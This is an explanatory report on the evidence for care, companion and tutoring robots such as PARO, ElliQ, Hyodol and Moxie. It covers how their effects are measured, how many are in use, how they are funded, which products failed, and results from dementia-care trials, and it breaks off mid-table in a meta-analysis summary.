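# Eldercare, childcare and tutoring robots: the evidence from trials and deployment

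## What are care and tutoring robots, and how is their effect measured?

Care robots help look after older, ill or disabled people, or take on some of the work of the staff and relatives who care for them. Tutoring robots mostly teach children, usually one narrow subject at a time, such as foreign words or arithmetic. Companies also sell robots that entertain children at home and others that do one or two chores. Unlike a chatbot on a phone, which may hold the same conversation, all of these robots are in the room with the people they serve, who may be able to touch or lean on them.

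The simplest way to sort them is by job.

| Job | Example | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep company | PARO | A furry seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it |
| Lift and move people | HAL | A powered frame that a care worker wears to spare the back while lifting |
| Monitor | Nemuri SCAN | A sensor pad under the mattress that lets staff see from another room whether a resident is asleep or out of bed |
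| Teach | NAO | A humanoid, 58 centimetres tall, that talks, gestures and walks |
| Entertain or mind children | Moxie | A tabletop character that chats and plays with a child |
| Do housework | Roomba | A disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round the floor |

Social robots, such as PARO, NAO and Moxie, are physical machines that interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or expression. Companion robots are social robots that offer company or comfort, often in the shape of an animal or a doll. Physical-care robots, such as HAL, help to lift, move or support a person's body. Humanoid robots have a roughly human shape, but their abilities differ, and some only talk and wave while others can pick things up. One robot can also have several uses. Teachers use NAO for vocabulary lessons, and therapists use it with autistic children. The humanoids that companies now want to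 put in people's homes would do many chores, whereas Roomba does one.

### One word for a bed sensor and a walking humanoid

Surveys and subsidy schemes use the word "robot" broadly. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard, which defines a robot as a programmed mechanism that moves itself or other things with some degree of autonomy. A sensor pad has no moving parts, so it does not meet this definition.

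Japan, which has subsidised care robots for longer than most countries, began with a similar idea. According to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as a device that senses information, decides something from it and takes physical action in response. A pad under a mattress senses and arguably decides, but a nurse takes the action. The pad does count under the looser definition of the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW), which treats as a care robot any device that applies robot technology and either makes the user more independent or lightens the carer's load. The ministry's slides include a monitoring sensor among the examples, along with a powered suit and a walking aid.

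What counts as a care robot affects every adoption figure. When the health ministry helped pay for robots at about 5,000 care homes and other providers under a 2015 budget, monitoring devices made up 61% of the total by its provisional count, and lifting devices 34%. Sorting the devices into groups can still put very different ones together. Eggleston and her colleagues divide them into transfer aids, mobility robots, and monitoring and communication systems. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes the last group as including both sensors that alert staff to falls and social robots that offer companionship. The government also seems to have noticed that "robot" is a poor fit for some of these devices. In June 2024 the two ministries revised their list of priority fields for care devices, and METI's *Priority Fields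 in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care Revised* (2024) records that they replaced "Robot Technology" in the list's title with "Technologies".

### What a robot has to do by itself

Engineers describe an independent robot as running a loop in which it perceives, decides, acts, and then perceives again to see what its action did. When a companion robot talks with a resident in a lounge, its microphone picks up the resident's voice along with the sound of the television. Software separates the two, turns the speech into text and estimates whether the resident has finished or only paused. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind current chatbots, writes a reply. Another program turns the reply into sound, while motors turn the head and move the arms in time with it. A robot that fetches a cup must instead find the cup, plan a path for the arm, close the hand with the right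 force and detect if the cup slips.

Errors accumulate over the steps of an exchange. If each of five steps goes right 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole exchange goes right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). LLMs have helped a great deal with deciding and speaking. In the 86 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, which run to mid-2025, the LLM typically made the high-level plan and older robotics methods handled the detailed movement. Hearing has been a weak point with the people who use tutoring robots. *Social robots* (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies of learning with such machines, reports frequent speech-recognition errors with young children and non-native speakers.

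Researchers often have a person operate the robot. In remote operation, someone elsewhere controls some or all of the robot's actions, whether or not the user knows. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, the operator is hidden and participants believe that the robot acts by itself. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) describes a range of operator control, from scripted lines and a few gestures to full control. In one intermediate arrangement, an experimenter approves each sentence that an LLM writes before the robot speaks it. In another, called "supervised autonomy", a therapist or teacher sets the goals and the robot works towards them alone.

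Researchers often use Wizard-of-Oz control, in which a hidden person operates the robot. In *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020), 24 studies used this method and 10 used an autonomous robot. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) reports that most robot therapies for the mental health of neurodivergent children have also relied on it, and calls it too costly and slow to sustain. Researchers still use hidden operators despite better AI, now to make up for unreliable language models.

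When a person operates the robot during a study, a good result is a result for the robot and the operator together. The child may have learned the words, but a school that buys only the robot isn't getting what the study tested, and a school that also hires an operator saves no labour. An operator can also make the robot perform worse. In a Dutch language study of 2019, an assistant steered the robot in real time, and the researcher complained that this slowed its answers. The first thing to check in a study is therefore whether the robot or a person was producing its speech.

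### Kinds of evidence

Staged demonstrations are the weakest evidence. A company's film of its robot folding a shirt shows that the robot folded that shirt at least once. It doesn't show how many failed attempts the company discarded, whether an operator stood off camera, or how the robot would handle a different shirt.

In a short laboratory study, researchers bring people in for a session or two and change one thing at a time, such as the robot's voice or manner, so they can tell what caused a reaction. Such a study doesn't show whether the reaction would last into a second week or occur in a noisy lounge.

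A before-and-after survey follows people for longer but has no comparison group. Children learn without a robot too, and they do better on a test the second time. De Winter and colleagues found that gains from the first test to the last averaged 1.08 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual standards of education. But in nearly all the studies that had a comparison group, that group improved as well. In dementia care, the lack of a comparison group can hide a benefit, because residents tend to decline over a year and a robot that slowed the decline would look useless.

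A randomised controlled trial deals with this by assigning the robot at random. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in age, health and temperament, and in ways nobody thought to measure, so any difference at the end comes from the robot or from luck. Sometimes researchers run a cluster trial, which assigns whole homes or classes instead of individuals, because a robot in a shared lounge reaches everyone there. Residents of one home resemble each other, so a trial of 200 people in ten homes gives less information than one that assigns 200 people individually. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, found 34 randomised studies of social robots in care and therapy, 10 of them cluster trials. Nine lasted only a single session. A trial doesn't show whether the result would hold without the research team, who often bring enthusiasm and repair the robots.

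Deployment data, such as staff records, usage logs and surveys of hundreds of nursing homes, come from robots in ordinary use. Homes that buy robots differ from homes that don't, and may be richer or better run. Researchers can sometimes get around this with a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to a home's quality affects whether it buys a robot. Eggleston and colleagues used the fact that Japanese prefectures planned to subsidise different numbers of robots, which made homes in some prefectures more likely to buy one. Comparing staffing across prefectures then gives an estimate of the robots' effect, as long as prefectures that planned more subsidies did not differ in some other way that also affects staffing. Data can support that assumption but not prove it. Records from public places have a different limitation. According to *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), most field studies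 cover isolated encounters and do not follow the same person over repeated visits.

Sales figures measure how many robots were bought, but not whether they are still in use. Sales also partly reflect any subsidies. In 2017, Japanese prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen.

### A worked example

Suppose a group of care homes tests a companion robot with 100 residents and randomly assigns 50 of them to a robot group. A care worker brings these residents the robot three times a week for ten weeks. The other 50 are the control group, and what they receive is called the control condition, which here is nothing extra. At the end, everyone fills in a mood questionnaire. The robot group averages 18 points and the control group 15.

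A three-point difference on an unfamiliar scale is hard to interpret, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much residents' scores vary. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the effect size is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. Researchers call this *d*, or *g* after a small correction. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.5 means the average robot user does better than about 69% of the control group.

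A trial with another 100 residents would have produced a slightly different result. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of average effects compatible with the data, runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 here. The robot group probably benefited, but the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large.

Now the homes run the trial again, but this time the control group gets a plush seal, which the same care worker brings just as often. The robot group averages 18 again and the plush group 17. The effect size falls to about 0.17, with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.6, so the data are consistent with a useful robot or a slightly harmful one. Two points of the robot's three-point lead in the first trial came from things the plush toy also supplied, most likely the visit and something soft to hold. A manager choosing between a robot and nothing needs the first trial, but one who could buy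 a much cheaper toy instead needs the second.

The second trial is also much harder to do well, because it needs far more people. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. That is 64 people for an effect of 0.5 and 576 for an effect of one-sixth. The 34 studies in Kim and Jeon's review had 2,476 participants in total, an average of about 73 per study with both groups combined.

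Real studies follow the same pattern. In the learning studies that de Winter and colleagues collected, robots had an average advantage of 0.75 over no teaching, 0.38 over a sham task (such as chatting with the robot without the lesson) and 0.20 over a screen. In care trials, the control condition may be usual care, a place on a waiting list, a reading or tablet session of the same length, a plush toy, or the same robot switched off.

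A single trial also cannot show whether another home should expect the same result. To estimate that, researchers pool several trials and calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall. Kim and Jeon did this for six trials that measured symptoms such as agitation and anxiety, mainly in people with dementia. They found a modest average benefit of 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.84, but the prediction interval ran from −0.42 to 1.30. The prediction interval is wider because it adds the variation between settings (a variance of 0.088 here) to the uncertainty about the average (about 0.025). The square root of the sum is 0.336, and multiplying by 2.57, the factor for six studies, gives 0.86 on either side of 0.44. The two intervals nearly coincide when trials have similar results, but these results varied enough that a manager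 could accept the average benefit and still not know whether a particular home would benefit.

The length of a trial can also affect its result. If the invented trial had stopped after one week, the gap might have been six points, because a moving, squeaking seal would still have been a novelty in a quiet lounge. The novelty effect is the part of the interest or benefit that comes from a thing being new and fades with use. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) defines long-term interaction as interaction that continues after this effect has faded. That definition sets no fixed number of weeks, and researchers still disagree about how long is long enough. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes how children's engagement can fall almost to nothing as the novelty fades, and warns that early sessions are a poor guide to later ones.

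### Why nobody can hide the robot

In a drug trial, the comparison group can take a dummy pill so that neither patients nor nurses know who got the real one. This is called blinding, and it keeps their hopes from affecting the results. Robot trials have no equivalent, because everyone can see whether there is a robot in the room. A switched-off robotic animal controls for the effects of its fur and weight, but people notice that it doesn't move. Residents with advanced dementia may not know they are in a study, but the staff who score their agitation usually do, and may have spent ten weeks hoping the robot would work.

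Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 studies they reviewed at low risk of bias. They put 30 in the middle category, "some concerns", and four at high risk. Lack of blinding was the most consistent reason. Researchers can reduce this bias by using an assessor who does not know which homes have robots, or by choosing outcomes that expectations are less likely to influence, such as a written vocabulary test or a count of the sedatives that nurses gave out.

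## How many are in use, and what became of earlier products?

Far more people have lived with a companion robot than the roughly 2,500 who took part in the trials Kim and Jeon reviewed. The American company Ageless Innovation (2026) reported that its Joy for All cats and dogs, which make animal noises and respond to touch, had passed 750,000 "adoptions" in 2025.

That figure has two weaknesses, which most figures in this field share. The seller did the counting, and it seems to have counted robot pets shipped, some of which must by now be out of use. Companies announce how many robots they have shipped, and public agencies announce how many they have given away, but hardly anyone publishes how many people still use theirs.

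### Counting the robots

PARO, the furry robot seal, has the longest record. It went on sale in Japan in March 2005, and PARO Robots U.S. put worldwide use at over 1,000 when it announced the American launch in late 2008. The Japan Times (2013) reported sales of about 3,000, including about 300 in Danish nursing homes. The latest worldwide figure, more than 6,000 in over 30 countries, comes from a document by Japan's space agency, JAXA (2019). Worldwide sales therefore averaged roughly 400 to 500 a year for over a decade.

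The counts seem to come from the developer, and the figure of 6,000 includes every PARO seal ever used, even any that have since worn out. Shibata (2025), PARO's inventor, gives the one count of robots in daily use, which was 22 in July 2025, all with Ukrainian refugees in Poland.

Numbers are easier to trace in New York State for ElliQ, a talking device that looks like a small lamp beside a screen and starts conversations unprompted. Fortune (2022) reported that state officials had bought 834 that year for older people whom local agencies had already identified as needing support. In September 2023 Fortune (2023) found that just over 300 had reached anyone, so counting purchases would have given nearly three times the number in homes. By that December the state's Office for the Aging had acquired 900 and handed out 750, according to *Chatty new AI-based companion robots are being used to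 helps seniors* (Spencer, 2023). The Post Millennial's *New York distributes 900 AI robot companions to combat loneliness in seniors*, relaying a New York Times report, later put the number given out at around 900.

The state's other robot programme is much larger and gets less attention. Preve (2026), in *Written Testimony on Family Caregiving in the United States and New York*, told a Senate committee that the Office for the Aging had provided more than 38,000 Ageless Innovation robotic cats and dogs since 2018. She also listed ElliQ but gave no number for it. On these figures, New York has given away about 40 robotic pets for every ElliQ.

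Figures for ElliQ are less precise outside New York. Spencer found 300 in Broward County, Florida, but Dor Skuler, chief executive of the maker, Intuition Robotics, would not give a national total. He did give a target of more than 100,000 within five years. In March 2026, a little under halfway through that period, the company reported in *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) that ElliQ was in "thousands of homes nationwide".

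The company does publish usage figures. Skuler told Spencer that the average user interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day even after six months, and the 2026 release reports 60 interactions a day in a pilot in Washington State. These figures are hard to interpret. ElliQ often speaks first, so the total depends on whether the company counts exchanges that the robot began. The Washington figure also comes from a survey of current participants, which would leave out anyone who had already sent the robot back.

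Hyodol, a soft doll made to look and talk like a grandchild, is the most widespread talking robot for older people among those that have been counted. In 2021, four years after distribution began, there were about 3,000 dolls across 50 South Korean local governments, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*. By September 2023, 137 local governments had adopted it, according to Aju Business Daily. The maker's latest figure, reported in Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), is around 14,500 in use, which covers dolls owned by individuals, rented out by governments and kept in nursing homes.

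Nobody independent seems to have checked the national total, but local announcements allow a rough check. The 2021 figures imply about 60 dolls per local government. Goheung County handed out 50 in December 2023 (Asia Business Daily, *Goheung-gun Distributes 'Hyodoli' to Elderly Living Alone*), and Gumi City provided 14 to people with mild dementia (Asia Business Daily, *Gumi Dementia Safety Center Provides AI Care Robot 'Hyodol' Service*). The maker's early figures therefore look plausible. However, Gumi offered its dolls only from November to May, and one doll could serve several people in turn, so the number of dolls and the number of people who have had one may differ considerably.

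China has many robots in care homes but no national count of them. Li, Chen and Yu (2026) report in *How large is China's companion robot market?*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the Shenzhen Nursing Home has been bringing in robots since 2019. By August 2026 it had machines that recited poetry, led tai chi, played Chinese chess and folded clothes. They add that homes in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou are buying robots too. An analyst at the research firm IDC told them that large-scale use was still developing. The only large number in the article is a seller's figure of over 10,000 pre-orders for a lifelike humanoid from the company UBTECH, which doesn't show how many are in use.

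Robots in schools are even harder to count. The largest single placement may be by the Japanese technology group SoftBank, which from 2017 lent about 2,000 of its Pepper humanoids free to public primary and lower secondary schools, mainly for programming lessons. That figure doesn't show how many schools would have paid for the robots, or how often teachers used them after the first term. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 200,000 service robots sold for professional use in 2024, but that total covers every profession, so it doesn't show how many went to schools.

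| Robot | Latest figure | Date | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy for All pets | Over 750,000 | 2025 | Maker | "Adoptions", worldwide or not unstated |
| Hyodol | About 14,500 | June 2026 | Maker | Dolls in use in South Korea |
| PARO | Over 6,000 | 2019 | Developer | Seals ever used, in over 30 countries |
| ElliQ, United States | "Thousands" | March 2026 | Maker | Homes |
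| ElliQ, New York State | About 900 | About 2024 | Not stated (press report) | Robots given away |
| Peppers in Japanese schools | About 2,000 | From 2017 | Maker | Robots on free loan |

Most older people don't have a care robot. O'Brien (2026), in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home*, observed that the closest thing many of them have, apart from a robot vacuum cleaner, is a speaker with a voice assistant such as Alexa.

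### Who pays, and how much

The person who lives with the robot often isn't the one who pays for it, and prices vary widely. A Joy for All pet costs more than $100. PARO's American list price was $6,000 at its launch in January 2009.

ElliQ's maker no longer charges for the hardware. IEEE Spectrum reported a pre-order price of $1,500, plus a subscription of $35 to $50 a month. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August 2026 that subscriptions started at $40 a month after a $250 starting fee. ElliQ's order page, *Annual Subscription*, lists higher prices of $49.99 a month on an annual plan or $59.99 month by month, with the same fee. The annual plan comes to about $850 in the first year and $3,250 over five years. Customers lease the device and have it only for as long as they keep paying.

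In Japan, public money can cover up to three-quarters of what a care home pays for a PARO, to a ceiling of ¥300,000 and for roughly one seal per ten residents, according to a Japanese-language release distributed by Kyodo News PR Wire. The money comes from the health ministry's care technology scheme, which the prefectures run. The scheme added support for people with dementia as a priority field from the 2025 financial year, and PARO was the first device it selected in that field. *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*, from AIST, the public research institute where Shibata developed PARO, notes that one city, Okayama, covers the seal under long-term care insurance.

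The US Food and Drug Administration has certified PARO as a medical device since 2009, and American payers treat it as one. Shibata (2022), a Japanese summary of planned trials with cancer patients, reports that public and private insurers reimburse a PARO session if a clinician has prescribed it for a diagnosed condition and a therapist or similar professional delivers it. It also reports that a separate federal fund pays nursing homes the full cost of buying the robot. This account comes from PARO's inventor and does not include the number of claims insurers have paid.

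ElliQ reached most of its American users through state and county agencies for older people, and health insurance is now starting to cover it. In March 2026 Washington became the first state to reimburse it under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The coverage applies to people who receive care at home under either of two long-term care programmes. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* reports no cap on the number of recipients. Wisconsin, Florida and New York provide ElliQ to selected groups, according to Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI*.

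To get this far, the company had to change how it made the case for ElliQ. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that it used to measure ElliQ's effect on older people's quality of life, but that health plans wanted to see a return on their money. He thinks ElliQ would be worth the money to a state if it delayed a person's move to a nursing home by a year.

Such funding can also disappear. Preve warned the Senate committee that federal cuts to Medicaid would put the most pressure on optional services, and she named home and community care, the category that includes Washington's ElliQ coverage. New York's aging office pays for ElliQ from a $2.9 million budget line for reducing isolation. Greg Olsen, the office's director, told state legislators that the proposed budget would continue the line, though he did not mention the robot (*Testimony of Greg Olsen*, 2025).

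Korean programmes are more fragmented. In Yeongdeok County, a credit cooperative sponsors 50 companion robots, a support centre for older people living alone pays for their upkeep, and county care staff deliver them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yeongdeok County Introduces AI Companion Robots... Offering Customized Comprehensive Care Services*. South Jeolla Province handed out 100 robot dogs under a health ministry pilot, according to Kim's *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression among elderly* (2026). *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026) reports that the ministry is now preparing a national programme, after years in which each local government ran its own.

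Charm Care, which runs more than 100 private care homes in Japan, has been trying out a walking humanoid robot at one of them since July 2026 and is investing ¥300 million in the robot's maker, according to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). Because of that investment, Charm Care isn't a neutral judge of the trial.

### Jibo

Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented Jibo in July 2014 as a robot for the whole family. It was a tabletop machine with a round, swivelling head and a screen for a face. The crowdfunding campaign showed it telling stories to children, taking photographs and passing on messages. Backers paid about $500 each, more than $3 million in total, and investors added tens of millions.

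Jibo's maker had planned to ship the robot at the end of 2015. It offered refunds to backers outside North America, and the first customers received their robots, by then priced at $899, in the autumn of 2017. Meanwhile, Amazon was selling a speaker that could answer questions, play music and set timers for a small fraction of that price. Reviewers liked Jibo's manner, but it could do less than the speaker. Sales seem to have stayed in the thousands.

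Jibo's maker laid off most of its staff in 2018 and sold its assets to an investment firm. In March 2019 the robot played owners a farewell message, thanking them for having it around and saying that the servers it needed for most functions would soon be shut down. NTT Disruption, part of the Japanese telecoms group NTT, bought the technology in 2020 for use in health care and education, but did not put the family robot back on sale.

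### Pepper

SoftBank unveiled Pepper, a child-sized humanoid on wheels, in June 2014 and promoted it as a robot that could read people's emotions. A year later it sold the first 1,000 to Japanese consumers and said they had sold out within a minute. The advertised price was ¥198,000, but monthly service and insurance fees over a three-year contract brought the total to more than ¥1 million.

Many Peppers ended up in shops, banks and care homes. Taipei Times (2018) described one at an exercise session for older people in Japan, where an 84-year-old called the robots wonderful and said they could be conversation partners for people living alone. However, Pepper's conversation was scripted, which becomes repetitive sooner for someone who hears it at home every day than for new customers in a shop.

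Reuters, citing sources inside the business, reported in June 2021 that SoftBank had stopped producing Pepper the previous year because of weak demand, after making about 27,000. That figure counts robots built, so it doesn't show how many are in use. SoftBank continued to support the Peppers already in use. In 2022 it sold its French robotics arm, Aldebaran, to a German group. Aldebaran also made NAO, the small humanoid used in many of the classroom and autism studies. Aldebaran collapsed in June 2025, and a Chinese company, Maxvision, bought its main assets the following month. Schools and laboratories with a NAO now depend on a third owner for parts and software.

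### Moxie

In 2020 Embodied, a Californian company, launched Moxie, a robot for children of about five to ten. The company promised that talking and playing with Moxie would help them practise social and emotional skills, such as taking turns or calming down. Moxie cost $1,499 at first and about $800 by the end. Embodied seems never to have published how many it sold.

In December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was closing. It said that a lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last moment, and that Moxie could not work without the company's servers. Most families would get no refund. Some of the children who used Moxie were six or seven years old, so Embodied also supplied a letter to help parents explain the loss to them.

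Within weeks, Embodied's engineers released OpenMoxie, free software that lets a family run a replacement server on a computer at home. They also released a final update that the robot had to receive while the old servers were still running. OpenMoxie still needs an account with an outside provider of language models, which generate what the robot says. Parents comfortable with this setup could keep the robot working, but it was probably too difficult for many families.

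### Depending on one company's servers

Moxie would have failed far more completely than Pepper because it depended on remote servers. An LLM good enough for open conversation was too large for the computer inside a child's toy, so the robot sent what it heard to the servers and received a reply. Every conversation therefore cost Embodied money after the sale. A company that charges once has to pay for its old customers' conversations out of new sales or new investment. If both run out, all the robots stop working at once, even if their hardware is sound.

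Subscriptions cover the continuing cost of serving existing customers. Those customers still depend on the company, and a lease like ElliQ's makes them more dependent because they don't get to keep the device when it ends.

Robots that work without a server fail one at a time, as their parts break. PARO and the Joy for All pets are of this kind and could outlast their makers. Sony's first Aibo robot dogs, sold from 1999, stayed in use long after production ended in 2006. Sony stopped repairing them in 2014, but independent engineers went on mending them with parts from broken ones. The 2018 Aibo uses a paid online service. Altoona Mirror's *Sony's dog robot offers companionship* (2026) reports that this version is also sold out and no longer made. How many of its features owners keep depends partly on how long Sony runs the service.

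Hyodol is an intermediate case. It can converse through ChatGPT, but it also has scripts that the company wrote, and if those are stored in the doll, it could still say some things after losing its server. *Can AI robots replace family?* describes a man in his sixties in Seoul whose Hyodol was away for a month of repairs. "I felt so empty," he said, even though he knew it was coming back. A local government that buys hundreds of dolls can at least ask, before it signs, what the maker will hand over if it closes, but a family that buys one robot has little chance of getting an answer.

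## Do companion robots help older people in care homes?

Most trials of companion robots in care homes have involved residents with dementia, and the robot researchers have tested most often is PARO, which looks like a furry seal. It is 57 centimetres long and weighs about 2.5 kilograms. When someone strokes it or speaks to it, it tilts its head, blinks, moves its flippers and coos or whistles. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of the claims made for assistive devices, reports that PARO has a basic model of emotions that lets it act happy, angry or sleepy, and that it can learn to respond to a name. Because PARO doesn't speak, a resident who has lost most of her language can still use it.

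*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the main reason to expect companion robots to help. At least half the residents of long-term care homes in Australia, the United States and Britain have dementia, and more than half of those have behavioural or psychological symptoms, such as agitation or depression. Doctors often prescribe psychotropic drugs first, although these have harmful side effects and don't reliably work. Live animals calm some residents but frighten others, and somebody has to look after a dog. Residents can stroke a robot seal without these problems.

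The seal may also help indirectly by giving residents and staff something to talk about. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a small study in which 30 residents occasionally met either PARO or a stuffed lion over 18 months. Residents talked more to PARO than to the lion, but both groups interacted more with the staff.

### PARO against a switched-off PARO

The largest trial took place in south-east Queensland, Australia, in 2014 and 2015. Moyle and her colleagues recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, 138 residents had sessions with PARO. In ten homes, 140 residents had the same sessions with a plush toy, a PARO with its robotic features disabled. In the other nine homes, 137 residents received their usual care.

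A research assistant brought the robot seal to each resident in the PARO group three afternoons a week for ten weeks, introduced it with the same short script, and left for 15 minutes. Nobody sat with the resident or led an activity, because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of the seal without the effect of a visitor. Residents received about 26 of the 30 planned sessions on average.

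The researchers filmed each resident for half an hour at the start and in weeks 1, 5, 10 and 15, and coders timed how long the person looked at the seal, talked, showed pleasure or seemed agitated. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire, scored from 14 to 70, about how often each resident had shown agitated behaviour in the past two weeks.

In video recordings, PARO held people's attention better than the toy did, with effect sizes of 0.61 for looking at the seal and 0.29 for talking. The gap in looking was at least as wide in week 10 (0.68) as in week 1 (0.59), so the novelty did not wear off within ten weeks. One possible reason is that these residents had severe dementia, with average scores of about 7 out of 30 on a screening test, and some may have found the seal new each time. Other groups may tire of a robot sooner. *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being*,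 by Jin, Shin and Kim, reviewed 24 recent studies of older people in care and at home, and found several in which the benefits shrank over time.

A home would mainly buy the seal to improve mood and reduce agitation. Compared with usual care, PARO slightly increased the time residents showed pleasure (0.20) and slightly reduced agitation on film (0.12), while the toy did not differ significantly from usual care on either measure. But when Moyle and colleagues compared PARO directly with the toy, they found no significant difference in pleasure or agitation, so these results don't show that the robotics made the difference. The PARO group also showed more anger on film than the usual-care group in weeks 1 and 5, though not significantly more in week 10. The researchers made dozens of such comparisons, so some of these small differences, good and bad, are probably due to chance.

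The staff questionnaire showed no significant difference between any of the groups. The PARO group ended up 1.89 points less agitated than the usual-care group, with a confidence interval from 5.81 points less to 2.02 points more. The standard deviation between residents was about 10 points, so the interval runs from a medium benefit to a small harm. Residents of the same home had somewhat similar scores (a correlation of 0.068), and with about 15 residents per home this multiplies the variance by 1 + 13.8 × 0.068, or about 1.9. For this outcome, the trial's 415 residents therefore gave about as much information as 214 people assigned individually. The trial didn't find a lasting benefit, but its results are compatible with a modest one.

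The film and questionnaire results may differ because they cover different periods. A resident can be calmer for fifteen minutes with a robot seal on her lap and as agitated as usual at bedtime. A slightly stricter coder in one group could also have produced a small difference in the film results, because each coder worked on only one of the three groups, to keep coders from learning about the others. However, the coders agreed closely when the researchers checked them against each other.

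### Trials that found larger effects

In a Norwegian trial led by Nina Jøranson, trained nurses ran small-group sessions with PARO for nursing-home residents with dementia, twice a week for 12 weeks. Residents of other units had their usual care. Kim and Jeon report that by the follow-up the PARO group had improved more than the usual-care group, by 5.5 points on an agitation scale (interval 0.1 to 11.0) and 3.9 points on a depression scale (0.4 to 7.3). Both intervals begin close to zero. Quality of life differed between the groups only among residents with severe dementia. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that it held steady for the PARO residents in that subgroup, who also used less psychotropic medication.

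The Norwegian residents got a robot seal, a nurse and a group activity, while the control group got none of these, so the trial can't separate their effects. An earlier New Zealand study came closer to isolating the robot's effect because its control group had crafts, films or bingo while the others had PARO. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists 17 people in each group and reports that depression and loneliness fell slightly with PARO, while quality of life did not change. The trial was very small, but its comparison is the relevant one for a home that already has a working activities programme.

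The trial results conflict on which residents benefit. A later analysis of the Australian data found that people with less agitation and milder cognitive impairment gained more, and recommended PARO only for residents with low to moderate agitation. The Norwegian quality-of-life result suggests that people with severe dementia benefit more. Kim and Jeon suggest targeting residents with moderate-to-severe dementia in units where symptoms are common. All these suggestions rely on subgroup comparisons, which are much less reliable than a trial's main result.

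More frequent sessions might help too. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) assigned six Japanese group homes to offer PARO for an hour either once or three times a week. Staff put the seal on a table in the day room, announced it, and otherwise left residents alone with it. After a month, care workers in the three-times-a-week homes rated their burden 3.29 points lower, relative to the once-a-week homes, on a scale that runs to 60. The difference in residents' symptoms was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

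This result is weak evidence for PARO. The trial had no group without the robot. The pandemic ended it early, so the analysis included 85 people instead of the planned 147, and the three-times-a-week group had milder symptoms from the start. The workers who rated the symptoms presumably also knew how often each person saw the robot. PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, co-wrote the paper.

The biggest effect on dementia symptoms came from a much cheaper robot, the Joy for All pet, which Hannah Bradwell and her colleagues tested in a four-month cluster trial in care homes. Kim and Jeon calculate an effect of 1.05 on a general inventory of dementia symptoms, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.59. Delusions, depression, anxiety, elation and apathy all fell. The interval is wide, as expected with only about 60 people, and large effects in small trials often shrink when the trial is repeated. Still,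 there is no evidence in these trials that a home needs a seal costing thousands of dollars, and a cat costing little more than $100 might do as well. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly in a large trial.

The main care-home trial of Pepper, SoftBank's talking humanoid robot, was part of a project called CARESSES, whose health research was led by Chris Papadopoulos. The researchers gave Pepper software that adapted its conversation to a resident's cultural background, and tested it in England and Japan with residents who did not have dementia. Some residents had this version for up to 18 hours over two weeks, some had a more limited version, and some had no robot. Emotional wellbeing improved more with the full version than with usual care. Kim and Jeon estimated the effect at 1.14 (interval 0.23 to 2.04). Loneliness improved slightly, but not significantly.

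Each group had only about a dozen people, and two weeks is short enough that novelty could explain much of the gain. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, also point out that the people who got the robot were unusually well educated. That could matter because the robot's main activity is conversation.

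Other trials showed little benefit. In Hong Kong, researchers gave residents with dementia Kabochan, a talking doll that looks like a small boy, and found no significant effect on depression or general cognitive ability. In a Spanish trial, robots did not improve the total symptom score of nursing-home residents, and people at a day centre who used PARO did slightly worse on quality of life than the control group.

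### What the trials show together

Kim and Jeon combined the results of 34 randomised studies from 17 countries. They found these by searching five databases and two trial registers up to April 2026 and screening 8,497 records. The review covered children as well as older people, and 14 of the studies concerned dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Kim and Jeon counted each group of participants only once in any one average, because the Australian trial had produced four papers and the Norwegian trial three.

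Kim and Jeon were able to combine figures from 20 of the studies. They calculated averages for seven outcomes, and the six averages in the table include older adults.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Average effect (g) | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 650 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
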